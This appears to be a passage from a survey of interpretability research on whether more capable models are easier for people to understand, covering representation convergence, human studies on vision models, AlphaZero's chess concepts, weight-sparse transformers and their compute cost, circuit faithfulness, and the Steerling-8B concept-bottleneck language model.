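They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models increasingly agreed on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only "a very weak trend" with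 CKA. Their main result used neighbour overlap, so the correction does little to weaken it.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) make a second, stronger critique in *Back into Plato's Cave*, observing that the original test used only 1,024 captioned pictures. In a set that small, a car's ten nearest neighbours may include anything vaguely car-like because there are no closer matches. With 15 million items, the vision model might pick cars in the same pose, while the language model might pick captions about the same make of car. For one such pair of models, overlap at ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the set grew. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

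Agreement should fall somewhat in the larger set, because the ten nearest items are about 1% of the small set but less than one in a million of the large one. When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% of each set instead, agreement held steady. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but differ on the details. Longer captions brought the models closer, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing information can't fully explain the differences.

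Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continued the original trend. They did not on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than the newer models' average agreement did. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

Researchers still disagree about which measure matters. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the conflicting results come from criteria at different positions in a single mathematical ordering, so two groups can disagree about convergence because they are testing for different things.

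The most encouraging result in this debate for the cost of legibility may be one that Koepke and colleagues used only as a baseline. Six language models from different families ranked the similarity of items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Labels made for one language model might therefore carry over well to the next, which would reduce the work of labeling. This is speculative, because the measurements used whole vectors rather than individual features, and a label that carried over would still need to make sense to a person.

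### Asking people to interpret image models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested directly whether people find larger models easier to understand in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Their nine image models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images. The smallest and oldest was GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, whose clarity had encouraged Olah to expect better models to be more interpretable.

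The team chose 767 units, such as individual channels, at random from the nine models. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new images activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

When the example images were real photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Larger models, larger training sets and better classification did not raise the score by a meaningful amount, and the newest designs scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried synthetic images, which a program generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible. With these images, the more accurate models tended to be harder to interpret, although the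 technique may favour GoogLeNet because earlier researchers developed it mostly on that model.

The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test images came from the extremes of each unit's response. The team repeated the test on two models, using less extreme images, starting with the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and nearly to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned what activates a unit most, which is only a small part of its behaviour.

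Zimmermann and colleagues also estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At that rate, about $3.60 per unit, testing the 12 million live features that Anthropic found at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $43 million.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later found a flaw in the test. It repeated the test for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on the other, apparently by working out what the unit did *not* respond to. When the original scores are measured from these baselines, the ranking of the two models reverses. The original study therefore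 isn't reliable evidence of small differences between models, though the flaw is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from scale.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two harder tasks. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in their own words. To avoid the problem of superposition, the team tested sparse autoencoder features rather than single units. They compared two supervised models, trained on labelled images, with four foundation models, pretrained for general use.

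| Image model | Training | Location score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Participants' confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, the smallest | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation, images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation, images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation, images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
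| SigLIP | Foundation, images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of matching size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on both location and agreement, so an auditor who chose the model that felt most understandable would have picked one of the worst.

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability, but six models are too few to establish that. In a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The correlations between interpretability and accuracy in image classification and segmentation were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. These results are compatible with no relationship, but also with a substantial trade-off. Only one pair of models in the table, ViT-S and ViT-B, differs in size but has similar training.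 The larger model did better on location and agreement, but one pair can't establish a trend.

Locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is confined to one part of the image, did predict interpretability. A feature that responds to a turtle's shell is easier to interpret than one spread across the whole scene because people can point to the shell. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, is one of the most capable models in the set and one of the easier foundation models to interpret. If that explanation is right, developers may be able to make models somewhat more legible through the training objective with little loss of capability, though Colin and colleagues caution that nobody has tested this tradeoff directly.

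Other evidence is more favourable to capable models. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) estimates interpretability with automatic measures checked against human judgements. Among convolutional networks, the older type of image model, smaller and less accurate ones usually scored lower. Vision transformers, the newer type, also tended to score low. These results are consistent with more capable models being easier to interpret within one kind of architecture, but with that benefit disappearing when developers switch to another. Training with a penalty that encourages sparse activity improved the scores.

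### Human similarity judgements and the visual cortex

Researchers can ask whether a model's similarity judgements match people's, instead of whether people can interpret a unit. This comparison matters because Colin and colleagues found that models that matched people's broad judgements of similarity also tended to have features that people could understand. Matching finer judgements, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, made no detectable difference.

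Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used 1.46 million responses to a task in which people saw images of three different objects and picked the odd one out. A model represents each image as a vector, and its answer is the image outside the most similar pair. People often disagree, for example about a knife, a table and a candelabra, so even a perfect predictor would match only about 67% of responses. Random guessing would match 33%.

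Better image classifiers were barely more likely to choose as people do. Across all the models, classification accuracy had a correlation of 0.099 with agreement with people on the odd one out, and the number of parameters had no visible effect. The training objective and the data mattered much more. Models trained on images with text, or on very large and varied collections of images, did best, but their scores levelled off. After a correction fitted to human responses, they all scored between 60% and 61.5%, although the image–text models' training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that still larger datasets would close the gap.

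The match also depended on the subject. The models represented animals and food well but did poorly with sports equipment and royal objects. A crown and a throne are related socially rather than visually, so training a network only to classify images does little to teach it the connection.

To compare vision models with the brain, researchers show the same images to a network and an animal, then check how well the network's activity predicts the recorded firing of the animal's neurons. More accurate networks once seemed to predict it better, but in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley and colleagues report that the most accurate networks have become worse at predicting activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of primate vision important for recognising objects.

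Larger surveys found a different pattern. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 vision models with brain recordings and found a correlation of 0.53 between classification accuracy and similarity to the brain, with diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that similarity to the brain rises with scale and then levels off, while similarity to primate behaviour keeps improving. These results can be reconciled with Linsley's, because a survey that includes many weak models will show a positive correlation even if similarity to the brain has levelled off or begun to fall among the strongest few. On that reading, image models became more brain-like as they improved, but this no longer holds for the best ones.

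The split between behaviour and neural activity matters for legibility because a system can increasingly make the choices a person would make without reaching them in the same way. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise found that models that made more human-like decisions were no easier to interpret.

### Training on human judgements

Developers can train for human-like organisation if capability doesn't bring it. The simplest method leaves the network unchanged and learns a matrix that stretches and rotates its vectors to fit human similarity judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a matrix fitted to some images improved agreement with people on other images, and on two other datasets collected with a different task. A matrix can't add information, so the networks must already have represented much of what people use to judge similarity, but weighted it differently.

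Fine-tuning the network itself can go further. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes AligNet, a method that trains vision models to match human similarity judgements. On one set of judgements, AligNet models matched people's answers 65.7% to 68.6% of the time, whereas people matched each other's 61.9% of the time. A model that learns the most common answer will match a randomly chosen person more often than another person with idiosyncratic tastes would, so it can beat the human figure without understanding people better than they understand each other.

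This training can make a model less useful. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports that in preliminary experiments, the more closely the transformed vectors matched human judgements, the less well they served other tasks. This trade-off between legibility and capability led the researchers to design a different transformation. Colin and colleagues cite several studies in which greater similarity to people improved performance across a range of tasks, so the loss isn't inevitable. A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that human judgements help with broad categories but are too coarse to preserve the distinctions a specialised task needs.

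The labour is easier to estimate. The preliminary experiments used 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people. Collecting them was a large effort, but it doesn't have to grow with the model, because the responses are about pictures and can be used to train a small network or a very large one. However, developers can't collect such responses for concepts that people don't have.

### AlphaZero: human concepts without human games

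DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Unlike language models and most image models, it had no human examples to imitate. It is also the kind of narrow system that Huh and colleagues say might not converge with others.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many human chess concepts inside it. They used probes, which are simple models trained to detect a chosen concept from the activity of one layer. They probed every layer at successive stages of training to see when and where each concept appeared. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the bishop pair, which is the advantage of still having both bishops, showed up most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late layers. Vladimir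 Kramnik, a former world champion, analyzed how AlphaZero's openings developed for the 2021 paper.

This is good evidence that some human concepts are useful enough for a system to discover independently, and that they can become clearer as the system gets stronger. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge these concepts make up, because a probe can find only the concepts researchers look for. A successful probe also shows only that a layer contains the information, not that the network uses it to choose a move.

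Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that probes based on a list of human concepts would miss. They kept only the candidates that could be taught to another AI system and were new compared with what people already knew. The team illustrated each remaining concept with chess positions in which it matters and used these to teach four top grandmasters. All four became better at solving such positions.

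Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may hold knowledge that people don't yet have but can grasp. For the concepts they taught, this supports Olah's 2019 hope that people could learn a superhuman system's abstractions with effort. But teaching them took a new extraction method, two rounds of filtering and some of the best chess players in the world. An auditor in medicine or engineering would need experts of similar standing, and there may be few or none.

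The filters also limit how far the conclusion extends. A candidate that another AI can't learn might be noise that the extraction mistook for a concept, or it might equally be a real part of AlphaZero's skill that is too intricate to teach through examples. The learnability filter removes both, so the most foreign concepts are the least likely to reach a grandmaster. The novelty filter removes concepts that people already know. Success in teaching the remaining concepts shows that the readable part of a superhuman system extends past existing human knowledge, but not how much of AlphaZero's play people could come to understand.

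Solving positions also requires less than understanding a concept. A grandmaster may learn to find the kind of move AlphaZero prefers without being able to explain why it works. That hardly matters to a player, but an overseer who has to judge whether a system's reasons are sound also needs the explanation.

There is since some evidence from chess that a network can be made more legible without weakening its play. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a network design that matches the structure of the board, so researchers can study the network's activity square by square. Adding it to Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine, raised the engine's rating by more than 100 Elo points, while major releases rarely gain more than 50. The network's features include familiar ideas such as forks and pins, along with less well-known patterns. However, a designer can build a chessboard's 64 squares and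 the game's fixed rules into a network. Language has no such ready-made structure, so a developer who wants a readable language model has to impose other constraints.

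## Weight-sparse transformers: circuits people can follow, and their compute cost

One such constraint limits the number of connections in the network. In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and every connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models in which almost every weight is zero. A zero weight has the same effect as no connection, so a person tracing what influences a neuron has only a few connections to follow.

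Sparse autoencoders also rely on sparsity, but of a different kind. Leo Gao, the lead author, explains the distinction in a forum note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. An autoencoder finds features that are rarely active, but each may still influence many others. Setting weights to zero limits how many others a feature can influence. It also rules out interference weights, which are useless connections that exist only because features overlap.

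### Training with few connections

For each token, a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream through its layers. Each layer reads some of the vector's entries, or channels, and adds its results back. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers use neurons to process each token separately. Gao and colleagues trained transformers of this kind, with a slightly modified GPT-2 architecture, on Python code that other OpenAI models had written.

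At every training step, the optimiser updates all the weights, and the program then keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. A weight at zero can return if a later update makes it large enough to be kept. The network starts fully connected, and the number of nonzero weights falls over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers also held three quarters of the activations at zero, which helped up to a point.

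The researchers made one exception to sparsity, a full table of how strongly each token predicts the next. Anyone can read such a table, and with it the model doesn't need to use its few other weights to store which tokens commonly follow each other.

### Circuit size as a measure

A model with fewer connections should be easier to follow. To measure this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

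They define a circuit's nodes very finely, as individual neurons, attention channels, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. Their pruning method gives every node an adjustable switch and trains the switches, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise

task loss + λ · (number of nodes kept)

where λ sets how strongly the method favours small circuits. A node that is switched off does not go to zero. Its activity stays at its average over the training text, so it can no longer respond to the input. The team then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the right token. Their interpretability score is the number of edges left, averaged over the tasks with a geometric mean.

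Circuits have to be compared at a fixed loss because pruning can shrink any circuit if the researcher accepts worse answers. Fixing the loss serves the same purpose as requiring equal coverage, but only for the behaviour in the task. The models must also have similar pretraining loss (the loss on the general training text), since a weaker model might have simple circuits only because it does less.

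Circuit size is only a proxy for how understandable a circuit is, since a circuit with few edges could still consist of nodes that nobody can make sense of. Results on 20 hand-picked tasks are also weak evidence about the rest of a model's behaviour. To check that small circuits were understandable, the team chose three that seemed simple and worked through them by hand. Each took a researcher about a day.

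### How one model closes a string

Quoted text in Python has to close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which compares a "query" at the current token with a "key" at each earlier token and copies "values" from the tokens that match best. The steps below come from the paper and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

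1. An opening single quote activates one residual channel and an opening double quote activates another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. Neuron 985 is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. Neuron 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. In attention layer 10, one head uses the detector as its key. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and ignores the text in between.
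4. The same head uses the type as its value. It therefore copies a positive number to the last token if the string opened with a double quote, and a negative number if it opened with a single one.
5. The output layer reads that number and predicts the matching quote.

This explanation holds up reasonably well outside the task. Fixing the query at a constant across all the training text raised the loss by only about 18% as much as removing the query did. Even on ordinary code, the node that carries the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But Gao and colleagues chose that example because it was clean, and other nodes respond to several unrelated things.

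A second circuit shows how an overseer could use this kind of understanding to predict a model's mistakes. The circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore lower the average, and a stray bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. The whole model made the expected mistakes in both cases. Diluting the signal with a long list also caused mistakes in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

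The other two circuits were harder to separate from the rest of the network. The main components of the quote circuit have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and parts that the team left out of the explanation add another 1,217. For the circuit that tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, the main components have 100 edges, and the explanation is only partial. The team thinks someone could find the quote circuit without knowing the task in advance, but doubts this for the others. An auditor looking for unknown behaviour would not know the task in advance.

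### What happens as the models grow

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives it smaller circuits but a worse pretraining loss, so each model size has a trade-off curve between capability and interpretability. Gao and colleagues found that widening the models while keeping the number of layers constant improves the whole curve. If the number of nonzero weights also stays constant, the wider model is both more capable and easier to interpret. It has more possible positions for the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

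At any given task loss, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models with similar pretraining loss. Training on more text improved pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it did not have the same benefit as increasing width.

The improvement has only held for small models. When the paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gao and colleagues still described it in the abstract as a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and people might need automated tools to read them. They also acknowledge that some of what capable models do may have no simple description.

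Under the present method, a training step takes about as much arithmetic as if every weight were in use, so the wider models with better scores also took more compute to train. The better trade-off in larger models therefore doesn't mean that legibility takes less compute as models grow. The paper gives only a single range for the compute multiplier, covering models of every size.

### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

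Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more compute than a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. At the low end, training a sparse model to match a dense model that cost $10 million to train would cost $1 billion. For a leading developer, either the expense or the months of waiting for more compute would be prohibitive.

The multiplier comes partly from the method and partly from the hardware, and the paper does not separate the two. The graphics processors that train language models do most of their arithmetic in Tensor Cores, units that multiply whole blocks of adjacent numbers. The surviving weights in a sparse model are scattered irregularly, so nearly every number in a block would be zero. A program that skips the zeros has to use the rest of the chip, which is about a sixteenth as fast. On Nvidia's H100, it performs about 60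 trillion operations a second, compared with about 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. With one weight in 1,000 nonzero, a perfectly efficient program that skips the zeros would still run about 60 times faster than one that multiplied them all. Much of the compute used in *running* a very sparse model may therefore be avoidable.

Training is harder to speed up. For each weight matrix, a training step involves three multiplications of about the same size. Two use the sparse weights, but the third, which calculates how each weight should change, multiplies two dense matrices. Skipping the zeros could therefore make training at most three times faster, unless someone finds a way to avoid most of the third multiplication. The optimiser also keeps running averages for every weight, and discarding the averages for weights at zero hurt the results. Many neurons stop activating altogether, which wastes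 the compute spent on them. Gao and colleagues consider these problems solvable but didn't pursue them, because the changes to their software would have slowed the research.

Specialised chips would remove only part of sparse models' efficiency disadvantage. A chip for sparse models needs wiring that can connect any weight to any arithmetic unit, which takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can't match dense ones in hardware efficiency and are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Better methods could greatly reduce the compute multiplier, but if this argument is right, it would stay well above one.

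In his forum note, Gao calls the extra compute "a terrible cost". He also sees having to train a new model as a downside, but accepts it to get clean circuits. The figure applies to weight sparsity, not to other ways of building in legibility, such as routing predictions through named concepts.

### Bridges to existing models

If sparse models can't compete with dense ones, they might still help people understand them. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back, so it works like a sparse autoencoder whose features come from another working model.

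Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also runs text through hybrids, which consist of the first layers of one model, a bridge, and the remaining layers of the other, and rewards them for matching the dense model's predictions. This pushes the sparse model to do its work in the same order as the dense one, layer by layer, rather than reach the same answers another way. There are too many possible hybrids to train them all, so the team used only those that switch models once.

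To test the bridges, the team changed the activity of a meaningful node in the sparse model and carried the change across to the dense model. When they altered the node that records the type of quote, the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote rose steeply. Changing a node that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, though less strongly.

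The tests covered only two hand-picked nodes in four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They show that the sparse model's nodes can be used to change information in the dense model, but they don't establish that the dense model uses the same circuit. Training the sparse model still takes compute, but that compute goes to interpreting the dense model and doesn't handicap the product. Gao and colleagues think that explaining a frontier model this way on all its training text would take a prohibitive amount of compute. They suggest bridging only a narrow and important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would save compute but cover less.

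### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

All of this assumes that a pruned circuit works the way the full model does. Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026) gives reasons to doubt that. Drori, working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, trained two-layer sparse models on a collection of simple English stories. The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, two of the three sparse models did, by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then ran four tests of whether they were faithful to the original model.

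The first was a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently assemble a mechanism that the model never had, although the false mechanism here took more nodes than the real one.

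Next, Drori compared attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends to the earlier name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token instead, but the circuit still chooses the right pronoun because the head's remaining value nodes respond only to names.

Individual nodes also behaved differently in the pruned circuit and the full model. One node separated questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. A label based on the circuit would therefore have been wrong for that node in the full model.

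The last test matters most for oversight. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the opposite gender to the second name works equally well. The full model also gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, so it must have been matching the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits used only the second name. An auditor who relied on such a circuit would wrongly predict the model's behavior on sentences where both names have the same gender.

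Part of the problem may be that the network rescales its activity before producing an output. Pruning removes most of the activity, so rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a few weak contributions can then determine the output. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits needed for the same task loss became much larger, so the published sizes may be too small. Fixing the scale was not a full solution, since it made circuits generalise better in one model and worse in another. The 16-fold advantage could still hold if pruning understates circuit sizes by the same factor in dense and sparse models, but nobody has repeated the comparison with a more faithful method.

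Drori criticizes the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their average values. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits fall short of stricter tests. They had also shown that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model ruins the model's performance on the task. That proves the nodes matter, but not that they play the same role in the full model as in the circuit.

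In the replies to Drori's post, one commenter found the evidence that nodes change roles "very crisp", but was surprised by the result on zeros because they had generally seen averages give smaller circuits. Another had seen the same problem in related work. If researchers can choose which of many nodes to disable, they can find a set whose effects cancel out to give almost any answer. The second commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to disable, so that a circuit passes only if it works whichever ones are chosen.

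Other ways of finding circuits have similar weaknesses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders, a popular tool for tracing circuits in dense models, on a toy model whose true workings are known. The transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output. Faithfulness is therefore a problem for circuit research generally, and checking for it adds to the work of understanding any model.

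### Single weights across all the text

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying what a single weight does wherever it matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this approach on the OpenAI sparse model, on Drori's sparse model and its dense counterpart, and on Pythia-70m, a small public dense model.

They set one weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text and record where its predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each a short piece of code. One rule, for example, is that the current word is "import" or "from". To score a rule, the team restores the weight only where the rule applies and calculates

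recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A recovery of 1 means those places account for all of the weight's effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else should then recover almost nothing. A weight counts as interpretable if restoring it where its best rule applies recovers at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that are nearly always true. The strictest version of the test requires the average score to hold up reliably over ten new samples of text.

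| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | On one fresh sample | Reliably, over ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and its relative advantage grows as the test gets stricter. The share of working weights explained is less impressive. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17–35% for sparse models, which matches the single fresh sample. The later paper's abstract gives 12–31%, but under its own strictest test at least 85% of the working weights have no reliable explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zeros need no explanation, so most parameters in these models are accounted for. This is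 true, but counting the zeros makes coverage look better than it is. A model with 99% of its weights at zero would have 99% coverage before anyone had explained any of its connections.

The rates probably understate what people could learn, because the rules can only refer to nearby tokens. One weight in a string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when its rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight previous tokens. Stronger language models also wrote better rules, as they had when labelling GPT-2's neurons, and pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points between models. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and all four models tested are very small. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim propose repeating the test on larger sparse models to see whether the clarity comes from sparse training or only from the models' small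 size.

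## Steerling-8B: a language model trained on human-readable concepts

A developer who trains a network with few connections still has to work out afterwards what each part means. A developer can instead choose the meanings before training and teach the network to use them. Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. In their paper on the model, Madsen and colleagues claim that the cost of legibility does not grow with scale and that larger models of this kind are easier to understand.

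### Whether interpretable models must be weaker

Researchers were arguing about this before large language models existed. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote in 2019 that there is usually no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for data with meaningful columns, such as medical histories. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, and she expected at least one of them to be simple enough to read. For high-stakes decisions, she advised using that model instead of explaining an opaque one after the fact.

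Images and text are harder, because a single pixel or token means little. In 2020, Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models for this kind of data. One network predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a second predicts the species from those concepts alone. On bird photographs and knee X-rays, these models were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks, and a person could change the answer by correcting a wrong concept.

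This kind of bottleneck works only if the named concepts are sufficient for the task. Later researchers loosened the bottleneck to recover lost accuracy. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues added a second channel for whatever the named concepts miss, so that the method could generate new data. Ismail later led the design of Steerling's architecture, which has the same second channel because no list of concepts covers everything a language model has to write.

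### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough, so it built one called Atlas. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had Mistral-Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, tag each passage with its subject, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million distinct tags, which the team grouped by similarity into 80,000 clusters. It discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral-Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Of the 33,732 concepts that remained, 38% concern science, 15% technology, 15% social science and 8% medicine.

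A smaller model then marked which concepts appear in each passage of a 1.5-trillion-token training corpus. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, this took about 2% as much compute as training Steerling. The compute needed for labeling depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it, and several models can share the same labels.

To check that the labels meant something to people, the team showed nine annotators the words most characteristic of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and mostly noise in 17%. In a second test on 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts 2.72. The labels compare well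 with human ones, although the word lists are often unclear.

Most of these concepts describe what a passage is about. Only eight labels are in the category the team calls alignment-relevant. An overseer could use the library to see that a model is using ideas about tax law, but would learn much less about whether it is trying to mislead someone.

### How an output is divided among concepts

Steerling's 32 transformer layers produce a vector h at each position in the text. An ordinary model passes h straight to an output layer, which gives every possible token a score called a logit. A higher logit makes the token more probable. Steerling has a concept layer in between, which divides the vector into three parts:

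h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the named concepts. The model estimates an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each concept, multiplies it by a learned direction Kᵢ and adds up the results. It builds the second part, û, the same way from 101,196 further concepts, which it develops during training and which are not labeled in advance. The residual, ε, is what remains.

The output layer is linear, so the logit for a token y is a sum of three terms:

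logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the output layer's vector for that token. The first term splits exactly into one number per named concept. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute at each position, so a reader has up to 160 contributions to look through.

Training rewards the model for predicting text and for matching the Atlas labels. Two further terms push û to capture what k̂ misses without repeating it. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its activations across a passage to estimate the probability that a concept appears at least once:

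1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

where kₜ is the concept's activation at token t. The model therefore has to learn for itself which words express the concept.

A concept's activation can also carry information that its label does not mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The numerical contribution would still be correct, but the explanation would mislead anyone who read only the label. To discourage this, for much of training the team fed the output layer the true labels instead of the model's own predictions.

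Steerling generates text by diffusion, filling in masked tokens within a block of 64 instead of always writing the next one. It therefore learns a representation of a missing token, which a user can substitute for parts of the prompt to estimate how much those parts affected the output. Steerling can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output.

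### Which exponents the concept layer shifts

To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. For each of these four families, they trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets and fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest loss.

The small, fixed offset they claim is a shift in the scaling exponents, so it doesn't mean that the concept models stay a constant distance behind ordinary ones. One exponent describes how the best model size grows with compute, and the other describes how the lowest loss falls. The compute multiplier depends on the second exponent, and even a fixed disadvantage there would make the multiplier grow with scale.

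The published exponents point in the opposite direction. The concept layer raises the loss exponent from 0.060 to 0.070 in autoregressive models and from 0.053 to 0.072 in diffusion models, so the concept models' loss falls faster as compute grows. Taken literally, these figures mean that each tenfold increase in compute reduces the multiplier by about 28% in the autoregressive family and about 46% in the diffusion family.

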